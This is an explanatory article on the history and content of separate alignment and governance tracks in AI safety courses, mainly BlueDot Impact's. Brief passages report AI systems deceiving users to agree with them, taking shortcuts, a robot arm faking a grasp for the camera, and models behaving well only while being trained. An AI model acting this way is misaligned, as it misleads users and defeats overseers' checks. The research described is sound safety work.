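# Separate alignment and governance tracks in AI safety courses and fellowships

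## What are the alignment track and the governance track?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than any built so far. Since 2022, its main introductory programs have taught it as two subjects. The alignment track covers ways to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend, and it mostly draws people with technical training. The governance track covers the laws, norms, institutions and agreements that shape how companies and governments build and use AI. Many research fellowships, which people often join after a course, sort applicants in a similar way.

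Other guides and programs in the field make the same division. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists governance and technical research separately among its AI career paths. ML4Good (2026), which runs bootcamps of about 20 people, scheduled its summer and autumn camps in Europe as a technical track and a "Governance & Strategy" track, on different dates. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an independent directory of funded programs, has one section for technical research programs and another for policy.

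### One example of each kind of work

A chatbot that answers a neutral question correctly may give a wrong answer to agree with a user who states a mistaken belief. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to train this habit out of two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Their method, PACT, trains a model to give its own honest answer in situations where it would otherwise deceive. The training target includes written reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and doesn't give in to it. The training also protects legitimate uses of the same context, such as following an operator's instructions or keeping a secret. On cases outside the training set, deception fell from over 50% to under 3%. However, further training could bring the deception back, and simulating that kind of attack during training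 to guard against it made the models worse at using context.

Alignment researchers also work on catching misbehaviour that they cannot yet prevent. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early proof of concept in which the company trained models to report when they had broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts.

One example of governance is a rule that requires developers to report large training runs. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provision of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model (the sort that underlies chatbots) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The law presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that the European Commission's *General-purpose AI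 obligations under the AI Act* describes as under review. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

The duty can apply before a model exists. Developers have to allocate computing power in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, according to a recital in the Act's preamble reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or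 €15 million.

California took a lighter approach with Senate Bill 53, which leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, attributes this approach to the speed of AI development. Regulating early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may allow harm to occur first, so the law is meant to produce evidence for later rules.

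The two kinds of work have different limits. Tang and Khanna's result doesn't oblige any company to use their method, and a developer can comply fully with Article 52 while its model still deceives people.

### Courses, fellowships and the way in

A cohort course is a part-time course of set readings that a small group discusses each week with a facilitator. The usual example is a course from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches online for free. Each week, a participant spends two or three hours on the reading and joins about eight others for a two-hour video call. Participants can also take the same material in five or six consecutive days.

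The organisers of a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 to concentrate on teaching. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) The courses were later called AI Safety Fundamentals, and older accounts use all three names for more or less the same project. BlueDot Impact's *About us* traces its origins to reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, and lists 20 staff, $71 million raised and $12.6 million awarded in grants. The organisation moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026.

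BlueDot Impact's pages give different figures for how many people it has taught. An older description gives 5,000, and the *About us* page gives more than 10,000. The newest figure, from the *AGI Strategy* page in early December 2026, is 12,000, although the same page also lists "10,000+ alumni". That figure includes everyone who has taken a course, even on biosecurity, so it is a poor guide to the size of the profession. BlueDot Impact estimates on its homepage that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well.

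Philanthropists fund the courses, which are free for participants. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists a three-year grant of $25,649,888 to BlueDot, recommended by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the online reference Longterm Wiki. Other providers also offer courses, some using BlueDot's material. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* follows BlueDot's curriculum in person, for students who want to see the whole field "before picking a lane". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announced a free introduction to AI safety on the teaching platform Coursera.

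Most BlueDot Impact students now begin with *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course for all backgrounds, and then specialise. The alignment track is *Technical AI Safety*, a 30-hour course for which students should already know the basics of how developers train language models. The governance track is *Frontier AI Governance*, a 40-hour course that requires no technical background, though engineers and researchers who are curious about policy are also welcome. *AGI Strategy* isn't required for either, but BlueDot strongly recommends taking it before *Technical AI Safety*.

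A fellowship is a funded research placement under a mentor that lasts weeks or months. MATS, an educational nonprofit, will run its next one for twelve weeks from January 2027 in Berkeley and London. It will pay fellows $6,400 a month and also provide housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers £12,000 for three months in London. Its fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before choosing a project with a supervisor, and they may produce anything from a journal article to an op-ed. Applicants go through a written application, a short reasoning test, a paid work test and an interview, whereas a free course may openly invite people to "apply anyway".

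A stream is a division of a fellowship with its own subject and often its own admission criteria, though programs use the word differently. In MATS's *Autumn 2026* listing, a "track" is a broad research area and a "stream" is the group around one or more mentors within it. Applicants choose tracks first and streams later. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists tracks that include Empirical, for hands-on experiments on model safety, and Policy and Governance.

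The usual route runs from an introductory course to a specialised one, then a fellowship, then a job at an AI company, government body or research organisation. BlueDot Impact lists eight fellowships, including MATS, as next steps for its technical graduates and offers to help them choose. Many people skip a stage. BlueDot Impact reports that 25% of its graduates get what it calls impactful roles within six months, and MATS reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Both programs select people who already want such work, and MATS selects from a competitive field, so neither figure shows how many would have found it without the program.

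### Compute governance and evaluations

Some work in AI safety calls for both kinds of training, and two areas of it come up repeatedly.

Compute governance means governing AI through the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run it. The European reporting duty is an example, because it is triggered by an amount of computation that a developer must plan for in advance.

Evaluations are safety-relevant tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) measures how often language models deceive while doing software-engineering tasks.

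Evaluations policy is the set of rules on who must run evaluations, to what standard, and what follows from a result. It would include a rule that a company must pass an outside test before it releases a model, but not the test itself.

The benchmark results show why "to what standard" matters. When the researchers told models to stay honest and allowed them to refuse unreasonable requests, the rate of what they class as active deception fell from 63.13% to 17.71%, and passive deception fell from 78.75% to 39.79%. The same models could look safe or unsafe depending on a few lines of instruction. A pass mark set by legislators therefore means little unless they also specify the test conditions, and to know which conditions matter, they need to understand how people build such tests.

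Lawmakers are now drafting such rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, while the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, whereas the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

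Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The people who do this auditing and verification will need to be able to read both statutes and test results.

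### Two claims about the split

A problem map is a person's picture of which AI risks matter, what causes them and which kinds of work would reduce them. One person may think the main danger is a model that pursues goals its makers never intended, and want better training methods. Another may blame companies racing each other under weak rules, and want regulation. Courses are meant to shape these maps. BlueDot tells researchers who have not yet surveyed the AI safety field that its technical course "gives you that map", and promises people who take AGI Strategy that they will leave with "an opinion on which threats matter".

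The claim that separate alignment and governance tracks trained two communities with different views of AI risk assumes that courses shape how students see the problem. A survey could support it by showing that graduates disagree more across tracks than within them, but that difference might have existed before the courses. An engineer who chooses the technical course may already think of AI risk as an engineering problem, and a lawyer who chooses the governance course may already think of it as a legal one. To rule out this selection effect, researchers would need to compare each person's answers at admission and at the end, or compare similar applicants who ended up in different tracks. They could also check whether students who took a shared course before specialising have more similar views than students who did not, as they should if separate teaching drives people apart.

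Two groups can agree on the dangers and still never work together. Evidence that the two tracks' graduates form separate "communities" should therefore include whether they write papers together, cite each other and move between the same employers. The claim would fail if the graduates of both tracks held much the same views, or if their views had differed just as much when they started.

The other claim is that the split left technical governance without a place. Technical governance is technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI, such as ways to verify that a developer is following a rule, and it includes much of compute governance and evaluations policy. A "place" could be a unit in a syllabus, a fellowship stream with mentors, or a job with a career path. The claim would gain support if both tracks left the subject out, if fellowships had nowhere to put applicants with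 mixed skills, or if employers could not fill jobs that required those skills. BlueDot tells its technical students that government institutes and company policy teams want people who understand the systems being regulated, and that there are too few of them. This is only weak evidence because it comes from an advertisement for a course.

A stream that opened in 2026 does not disprove a claim about 2022, though it would suggest that the gap was closing. A shortage of people in technical governance could also have causes other than the split. Young subjects have few experienced people to teach them, and an engineer who can earn far more at an AI company may not want to spend a year on inspection rules. The split would be a more likely cause if programs that taught the two subjects together sent more people into technical governance than programs that kept them apart, and if both drew applicants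 with similar backgrounds.

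## Why did the first courses split in two?

The split began in the summer of 2021, when EA Cambridge was running an online course in AI safety and some people wanted to study governance. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good.) The organisers gave those people a short governance syllabus in place of the last three weeks of the technical one. By January 2022, governance had its own course.

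### From a discussion group to a syllabus

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Nobody was sure whether members needed to know machine learning. Newcomers tended to stop coming, presumably because they felt out of their depth, and the most knowledgeable members got little from the discussions. The regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, which depended on what the group had happened to read.

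In November 2020, Dewi Erwan, an organiser at EA Cambridge, talked about the local scene with Richard Ngo. Ngo, who had worked as a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, offered to put together a syllabus introducing the subject in a sensible order.

Ngo had little time to write new material, so the syllabus consisted mostly of existing papers, posts and videos. The cohort format came from courses that effective altruism groups already ran at universities. In the comments on *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), Ngo explained these choices and said the aim was to make what would have helped "my past self the most". That past self was an engineer, which probably helps explain why the course suited technical people best. The founder of RAISE, an earlier project that had tried and failed to write its own AI safety teaching material, commented under the same post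 that using existing readings made a course far easier to produce. Existing readings also made it easy to swap some weeks of a course for others, or to assemble a second course.

The pilot ran for seven weeks between January and March 2021. Its ten participants were leaders of local AI safety groups in various countries. Ngo and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger each led a cohort of five. The organisers wanted to test the syllabus and train people who could facilitate later rounds.

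### The summer of 2021

Ngo revised the syllabus, and the organisers opened applications for a larger round in late May. Erwan expected about 50 applications. They received either 268 or 258, since the organisers' account gives both figures, and they suggest that lockdowns may explain part of the interest. They accepted 168 people and had found 28 facilitators for them.

Each week from mid-July to the end of August, participants read for about two hours and then met in groups of about five for a 90-minute video call. Those who knew little machine learning could start with a talk by Ngo on the basics. Afterwards, participants could spend about ten hours on a project of their own if they wanted.

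To avoid repeating the old discussion group's mistake, the organisers ranked everyone, including facilitators, by their estimates of each person's prior knowledge of AI safety, machine learning expertise and career level. They divided the ranking into batches of 15 participants, added three facilitators of similar rank to each batch, and used a scheduling program to find times that would split the batch into three cohorts of five.

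This ranking had no category for policy knowledge, although three of the 28 facilitators focused on policy or governance. The organisers sorted all 28 by technical training: 11 had the equivalent of an undergraduate degree in computer science, 13 had machine-learning skills but no doctorate, three had a doctorate, and one was a professional. They later called these categories rough and made the next application form more explicit.

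The organisers added a governance track because, they wrote, there was "some demand" for one, though they gave no number. Governance cohorts read the same material as everyone else for the first four weeks, then followed a short separate syllabus for the final three. These cohorts can't have had many participants. Five facilitators led two cohorts each, and even if all three policy facilitators were among the five, they would have taught about 30 of the 168 participants.

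Little feedback on the governance material is available. Of the 168 participants, 83 filled in the final survey, and the organisers published a selection of their comments. One participant liked the overview of AI safety but did not feel ready to form intelligent opinions on some of it, giving the governance agenda as an example because it seemed to repeat intuitions and open questions instead of conveying knowledge. This is only one comment, and it is unclear whether the participant was in a governance cohort. If the reading was a research agenda, as the wording suggests, open questions are to be expected. Still, the complaint reflects a real difficulty in teaching governance in 2021. There was less settled material to choose from, and the quality of the available readings limited any course built from them.

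Other comments suggest that some participants benefited from the mix of subjects. One became less optimistic that aligning a single AI system with a single person would be enough, and more worried about incentive problems and societal problems. Another thought the AI safety community was too insular and needed more contact with other disciplines.

The survey also covered careers, the main purpose of the exercise. At the end of the course, respondents put their likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68% on average, and estimated from memory that it had been 57.5% beforehand. People who disliked the course were probably less likely to respond.

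### From three weeks to a full course

In October 2021, the organisers still planned to repeat the summer arrangement. When a reader of *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* asked for the governance readings, the reply was a rough list that would replace weeks five to seven. The organisers also told applicants that the governance track would probably be accessible to people from a wider range of academic backgrounds.

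The plan changed within weeks, and on 29 November they released a governance syllabus with eight weeks of readings followed by a four-week project. Organisers from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a group concerned with risks to humanity's survival, had designed it with Ngo. Its announcement, *AI Governance Course* (2021), argued that no existing introduction to the field could reach many people while offering breadth, depth, accountability and career information, and that introductions with even a few of these qualities were hard to find.

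From January to March 2022, the two courses ran side by side as tracks of one program. The organisers paid facilitators £800 each. Their call for volunteers, *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme* (2021), asked for people who already knew at least half of the readings in either syllabus, so a facilitator no longer had to know both subjects. According to the call, the program's purpose was to create "future researchers and policymakers".

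The round was much larger than the one before. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports 450 applications and 342 offers for the alignment track, at a cost of about £440 per student. The organisers' job advertisement, *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer* (2022), gives 520 participants for the whole round. Subtracting the 342 alignment offers leaves about 180 people, or roughly a third, for governance. This is only a guess, because the advertisement's figures are loose. It gives 230 participants for the summer of 2021, when the organisers had accepted 168.

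On these figures, governance grew from a few cohorts to a substantial course in half a year, but not everyone thought the course itself added much. In the comments on *AI strategy career pipeline*, someone who had facilitated it in early 2022 estimated that the syllabus supplied about 90% of the value, and advised people to read it on their own rather than wait for the next round. Another commenter complained that the organisers had hardly updated the syllabus and that nobody had published a better one.

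### A theory of the field, or a way of handling applicants?

The organisers never argued that alignment and governance were separate problems. The reasons they gave were about people.

The organizers thought participants learned best among others who knew about as much as they did. The facilitators who answered the 2021 survey generally agreed that matching people by expertise was important. Five people can't spend ninety minutes discussing a technique for training neural networks if two of them are new to neural networks, and explaining the basics to those two would bore the others. The course already grouped participants by expertise, and a separate track for people with other backgrounds extended that method.

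The organisers also distinguished the tracks by career. They offered the alignment track to people with a background in mathematics or computer science who were considering technical research, and the governance track to people considering a career in policy. Only the alignment description included a background. A computer scientist who wanted to work on regulation had the background for alignment but the ambition for governance, and had to choose between the tracks.

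A shortage of qualified facilitators was another reason to split the courses. The organisers expected it to limit the 2022 round, and mixed cohorts would have needed facilitators who could handle both subjects, who were presumably even scarcer.

The split also seems to reflect a theory of the field. Ngo's October 2021 syllabus had one week on governance, the last before the projects, in a second half otherwise about technical solutions. A student who followed it would reasonably conclude that alignment was the main subject and governance a supplement. The organisers described the governance track as time spent on governance "as opposed to technical AI safety work". The summer 2021 arrangement implied a view of the field in which everyone first studies the same problem and then specialises in one kind of response.

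But the summer arrangement lasted for one round, and the organisers don't seem to have defended it or regretted its loss. Their published list of uncertainties about the program included whether to admit more people or choose more carefully, whether four weeks was long enough for a project, and whether to reshuffle cohorts halfway through, but not whether to teach alignment and governance together. Ngo's own career is hard to reconcile with a belief that the two subjects need different people. By December 2021 Ngo, a former engineer, was working on OpenAI's policy team while maintaining the alignment syllabus and advising on the governance one.

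The practical explanation is the better supported of the two. However, the organisers partly determined who applied by advertising the summer round on AI safety mailing lists and in effective altruism groups, where interest in the technical problem was already strong.

Participants also chose a track by background and ambition before they had read any of the material, so a selection effect is likely. BlueDot Impact's review of its 2022 alignment course found that 123 of the 342 participants were working on AI safety about full-time two years later, 105 more than at the start. Of those 105, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to do such work.

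### Two scales for two courses

The organisers took the two-track model with them to BlueDot Impact. BlueDot Impact dates its own expansion into governance to 2023, but the course's governance track had already run in early 2022.

In 2023 the two courses no longer ran at the same time. The alignment course ran from February to April. BlueDot Impact had planned the governance course for early in the year, but the one it advertised ran from July to September. For the alignment course, BlueDot said it was most excited about applicants in a strong position to pursue technical research, such as software engineers and students of technical subjects. It expected people with other backgrounds to make up a quarter to a half of that course, and it expected a different mix of people on the governance course.

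The organisers also changed how they sorted students. In 2021 they had ranked everyone partly on machine learning. In 2023 BlueDot grouped alignment students by their machine-learning experience and knowledge of AI safety, and governance students by their policy expertise (BlueDot Impact, 2023). This was fairer to civil servants, who would have come near the bottom of the old ranking. It also meant that a person with some of each skill counted as a partial beginner on either course.

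BlueDot's 2023 announcement listed three groups that the governance course could particularly help, including people with a technical background who wanted to use their skills on governance. But the courses no longer included weeks in which future engineers and future officials followed the same syllabus. BlueDot's website presented the courses as alternatives, and AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, which described a five-day version of the alignment course, called the governance course "likely a much better match" for policymakers.

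The software and staff work behind the courses also favoured a separate course for each subject, because the organisers could add a new subject by copying a format that already worked. By 2022 they had a script that clustered participants by background and another program that divided each cluster into cohorts. They used the same system for a course on alternative proteins, which drew 400 participants in its second round, and hoped to add about ten more programs in the coming years.

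### The syllabi in university groups

Anyone could read the syllabi for free, so student groups could run the courses without EA Cambridge or BlueDot. The organisers encouraged this and planned to package their systems for local groups to use. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023), a charity that supports local effective altruism groups, listed the alignment and governance syllabi side by side in its resources, but only the alignment syllabus came with a version for groups that preferred to do the reading during the meeting.

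Student groups at Harvard and MIT had made that version in the autumn of 2022, adapting the alignment syllabus into weekly two-hour meetings in which participants alternated between silent reading and discussion. According to *AGISF adaptation for in person groups*, which recommended the adapted syllabus to other groups, it dropped the projects and a few topics, including governance. Ngo also gave governance less room in the 2022 version of the alignment syllabus, where it no longer had its own week but shared one with careers advice and agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an AI system relates to its surroundings.

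The Harvard and MIT groups taught governance separately, on a much smaller scale. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) reports that about 130 students were in 13 introductory alignment groups that autumn, and 15 were in two governance groups. By the time of the report, about 60 of the 130 were still attending, compared with 14 of the 15 governance students. A reader who planned to copy the model at Stanford suspected that the 15 had already been interested in governance.

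The ratio of nearly nine to one is a poor measure of what students wanted, because the organisers had advertised mainly to students in advanced computer science and mathematics courses and had presented alignment as an interesting technical problem first and an ethical cause second. They considered this one of their successes. They also regretted that the most technical readings came late in the syllabus, after many participants had dropped out, and planned to move them earlier.

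Elsewhere, small groups had to decide whether a second track was worth the effort. In the comments on that report, an organiser at the University of Southern California (USC) called governance interesting and important, but said that all the group's members were stronger in technical subjects than in philosophy, politics or economics. The organiser asked whether to recruit non-technical students for a governance track or spend the time on existing members. The reply addressed several of the organiser's other questions but not this one.

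Many groups seem to have settled for alignment. *Signup for our Technical AI Safety course*, an advertisement from AISIG, a local group in the Dutch city of Groningen, lists groups at Delft, Harvard, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, MIT and Utrecht as users of the alignment course, though at least the Harvard and MIT groups also taught some governance. CUEA, the effective altruism group at Columbia University, wrote its own four-week syllabus, which covered governance in part of the final week and listed the full governance syllabus as optional reading.

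Some groups combined alignment and governance in one course. AI Safety USC put both in a single syllabus and warned that participants who knew one area well might find the other less interesting. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group that covers both technical safety and AI policy.

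## What did each course teach, and what did it leave out?

BlueDot Impact ran an alignment course in spring 2023 and a governance course that summer. For both, it divided the readings into core ones, which it expected everyone to do, and optional ones, and it estimated how long each unit's core readings would take. The table combines the estimates from two pages of the alignment course, *Unit 6* (2023) and *Unit 8* (2023), with those from the governance course's *Unit 8* page (2023) and careers reading list.

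| Unit | Alignment course | Minutes | Governance course | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Introduction to machine learning (optional) | 45 | – | – |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | 110 | Introduction to machine learning | 120 |
| 2 | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence | 80 | Potential catastrophic risks from AI | 76 |
| 3 | Goal misgeneralisation | 100 | Challenges in achieving AI safety | 76 |
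| 4 | Task decomposition for scalable oversight | 110 | AI standards and regulations | 100 |
| 5 | Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight | 85 | Closing regulatory gaps through non-proliferation | 101 |
| 6 | Interpretability | 120 | Closing regulatory gaps through international agreements | 101 |
| 7 | Governance | 94 | Additional proposals | 58 |
| 8 | Agent foundations | 100 | Career advice | 90 |
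| 9 | Careers and projects | 55 | Projects | – |

Units 7 and 8 of the alignment course were alternatives. According to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a paid facilitator's notes on the spring round, governance was the default, but a cohort could choose agent foundations instead. The facilitator preferred governance, but their cohort chose agent foundations.

### Two pictures of the problem

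The alignment syllabus began with what AI systems might become, then turned to how training can go wrong. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they often train a system to raise a reward, which is a score for its behaviour. Unit 2 covered reward misspecification, in which the score fails to capture what the developers intended. In an example from the facilitator's notes, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to grab a ball, but the arm placed itself between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to have grabbed the ball. The unit also covered instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power.

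Unit 3 covered goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The worst case in the notes is a system that behaves well during training because it knows it is being trained, and pursues its own goals afterwards.

The next three units covered remedies, including scalable oversight, which means supervising models in ways that still work once they are as capable as people or more so. One approach breaks a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. In one reading, a model summarised sections of a novel and then summarised the summaries, so that people could judge its work without reading the book. Another approach uses one AI system to find faults in another. Unit 6 covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

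These six units contained about ten hours of reading on how a system can go wrong and how researchers might prevent or detect it. None was about companies, governments or the competition between them. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* described the subject as open questions about how to build systems that are controllable, interpretable and aligned with people's intentions.

The governance syllabus began with two hours on machine learning and then covered the kinds of catastrophe AI could cause. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* lists powerful AI systems in conflict with human interests, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and conflicts that AI makes worse. The first of these, misalignment, is the main subject of the alignment course.

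Unit 4 was about standards and regulation for AI developers, and the two units after it were about countries that might not regulate. One proposal was that a "cautious coalition" of countries should stay ahead in AI through export controls on hardware, information security and immigration policy, and use its lead to reduce the risks. The other was to bring more countries into the coalition by treaty, with ways of checking compliance that protect each side's secrets. Together, these two units took up 202 of the course's 722 minutes of reading, twice as much as Unit 4.

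The alignment readings concentrate on finding methods that work, but leave open whether a company racing its competitors would use them. The governance readings focus on getting developers and countries to adopt safe practices, and leave others to develop those practices.

BlueDot Impact's *Standards and regulations primer* (2023), a core reading in unit 4, listed practices that rules might require: model evaluations, reviews of training plans, information security, safeguarded deployment and safe training. It acknowledged that these ideas were "technically immature to varying degrees". The course moved on to export controls the following week.

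### The overlap, in minutes

The facilitator's notes and BlueDot Impact's own estimates nearly match on how much each course covered the other's subject. The notes on the governance course are on the same website, under the title *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*. The comparison below counts the alignment course's governance unit as governance content, and the governance course's unit on challenges in achieving AI safety, which explains why safety is hard, as alignment content.

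| Source of the times | Governance in the alignment course | "Challenges in achieving AI safety" in the governance course |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's notes | 80 of 650 minutes (12%) | 80 of 695 minutes (12%) |
| BlueDot Impact's estimates | 94 of 699 minutes (13%) | 76 of 722 minutes (11%) |
| BlueDot Impact's estimates, for cohorts that chose agent foundations | 0 of 705 minutes | – |

The alignment course's totals leave out its optional introduction and careers unit. Including both lowers the governance share of its reading from 13% to 12%. Leaving the careers unit out of the governance course's total raises the safety share of its reading from 11% to 12%. With either count, each course gave about an eighth of its reading to the other subject, unless an alignment cohort had replaced governance with agent foundations.

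The times in the notes are within 20 minutes of BlueDot Impact's official estimates for every unit except the optional introduction to machine learning, which is about 165 minutes in the notes and 45 in the official estimate.

These figures are based on estimated study times, not measurements of what students did. BlueDot Impact's listing for the self-paced *AI Governance Course* gives two hours a unit, or about 16 hours in total, but the unit times add up to 12. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024), an internal review that BlueDot Impact published, reported that a few participants in a later round found the estimates too low. At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact could not tell whether students were doing the readings. The percentages would still hold if the estimates were wrong by a similar proportion in every unit.

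Governance came near the end of the alignment course, and Jones's best estimate is that 44% of participants attended the final session of the 2023 teaching phase. Some of them were in cohorts that had chosen agent foundations instead of governance. Most people who joined the course that year may therefore well have never taken part in a discussion of governance.

Governance students, by contrast, could not swap out the unit on why safety is hard, and they covered some of the same material a week earlier. Two of the five core readings in BlueDot Impact's Unit 2, on catastrophic risks, were about alignment. One argued for more technical work on it, and the other collected cases of AI systems that follow their instructions literally but in unintended ways. Alignment made up between 11% and 21% of the governance course, where the higher figure also counts all of Unit 2. The introduction to machine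 learning was the longest unit in the governance course, while the alignment course had no equivalent introduction to how governments work.

The reading lists had little in common beyond these basics. Seven of the governance course's 41 core readings also appear among the alignment readings in the facilitator's notes. Four are introductions to neural networks and deep learning, and another is the collection of cases about instructions. The other two come from the alignment course's governance week. Holden Karnofsky's essay on the "deployment problem" is about when cautious developers should release powerful AI while others race ahead. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A research agenda* was optional for alignment students.

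Governance students also read about why alignment is difficult, in pieces such as *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, but they did not have to read about the methods researchers were trying. A survey of those methods, *What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, was optional reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*. Jones found that optional texts in the March 2024 alignment course rarely had more than 20 readers each. If governance students behaved similarly in 2023, few of them will have known what scalable oversight was, although regulators would eventually have to decide whether such methods were good enough.

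### Where the compute and evaluations readings were

The governance course had most of the material that calls for both technical and policy skills. In BlueDot Impact's Unit 4, on standards and regulations, students read Toby Shevlane's *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* and Beth Barnes's *Safety Evaluations and Standards for AI*, both from 2023. In Unit 5, they read Lennart Heim's *Introduction to Compute Governance* and a primer on AI chips. Unit 6 included Yonadav Shavit's paper on verifying compliance with rules about large training runs by monitoring computing power, and a survey of new cryptographic technologies.

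The unit on non-proliferation covered chips, as something one group of countries could keep from another, and the unit on international agreements covered monitoring, as a way to make a treaty enforceable. Both placements are reasonable, but a student guided by the unit titles would see compute governance as a branch of foreign policy and might not notice the engineering questions, such as what a chip would have to record and how a developer might falsify the record.

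The alignment course included some reading on compute, but cohorts missed it if they chose agent foundations over the governance week. The facilitator's notes list Heim's earlier *Transformative AI and Compute* among the core readings for the governance week. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7*, the official page for that week, makes Heim's piece optional and has a different core reading, *Verifying Agreements on Large Scale ML Training via Compute Monitoring*, which was probably an earlier version of Shavit's paper, given the similar title. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8*, the agent foundations alternative, consisted mostly of theory about ideal reasoners and how an agent should make decisions. Its reading closest to governance was *Cooperation, Conflict and Transformative AI*.

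Alignment students also read about evaluations, but as a research technique. The adversarial unit included a paper on using language models to attack other language models, and the interpretability readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* included work on getting models to write evaluations. Governance students read about evaluations as a requirement that regulations might impose. Neither course had a unit that followed an evaluation from its design, through the conditions under which evaluators run it, to its use by a regulator. Those conditions can change the result drastically.

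Information security was the only mixed subject that got more weight in the alignment course than in the governance course. An article on its importance for AI was a core reading in the alignment course's governance week but optional in the governance course.

The governance course did name the mixed field in its careers week. The essay *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* was a core reading that week, and the course description mentions "technical governance", in quotation marks, as one kind of work that graduates might do. Students also read Sam Clarke's *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023), which draws on interviews with a few people who were hiring in the field. Clarke reported a particular shortage of technical researchers who could take on questions that nobody had yet defined precisely, which takes both technical expertise and an aptitude for high-level strategy. Students therefore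 heard about this demand when the teaching was over.

### Reading about it and doing it

Neither course aimed to teach practical skills. Ngo said in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* that the course did not set out to teach programming or machine learning, and BlueDot Impact gave applicants to the governance course much the same warning in *AI Governance Course*. This limit is sensible for a part-time course of about five hours a week, but it has more serious consequences for compute governance and evaluations policy than for other subjects. A future alignment researcher could use textbooks, online courses or a job in industry to learn to train models, but there were far fewer resources for learning how to secure a chip against tampering, or how to write a test standard that a company could not pass simply by training its model on the test.

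Students read about hardware monitoring and safety standards, but the syllabi had no unit on working with hardware or drafting standards.

Students could in principle have made up for this in the project phase at the end, but few did in the spring 2023 alignment course, where only 17% of participants submitted a project. BlueDot Impact was running projects for the first time, and it later wrote in *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) that they had focused on things like career planning when students should have been doing research. By BlueDot Impact's account, the governance projects that summer went better. The facilitator's notes follow one project track, on building the field of AI governance, whose readings included lessons from the growth of public health as a profession.

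The alignment course became more practical in 2024. Jones lists new activities in which participants tried to make real AI models misbehave and explored features that researchers had found inside a model using a tool called a sparse autoencoder. In the end-of-course survey, 6% of respondents still asked for more technical content, and BlueDot Impact added optional technical exercises to three sessions. Jones also considered dividing the course by technical skill but concluded there was no need, because very low ratings came about equally from people who found a reading too easy and people who found it too hard, often for the same reading.

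One of the most political exercises in either course was in the first week of the 2024 alignment course. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* allots it 45 minutes. Participants are told that a secretive company will release an AI system within 24 hours that can do many remote jobs, and that they are the only outsiders who know. They have to decide what to do, and one of the prompts is about who could stop the release. The facilitator then reveals that world leaders took the warning seriously but acted too late, and that North Korea has stolen the model and is making threats. The activity shows that aspiring engineers could discuss governance before they had learned any of the technical material.

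### The technical governance session of 2024

BlueDot Impact did not run the alignment course again until March 2024, by which time it had rewritten the curriculum. The sixth of the seven main sessions, "Technical governance approaches", was the first in either course devoted to that subject.

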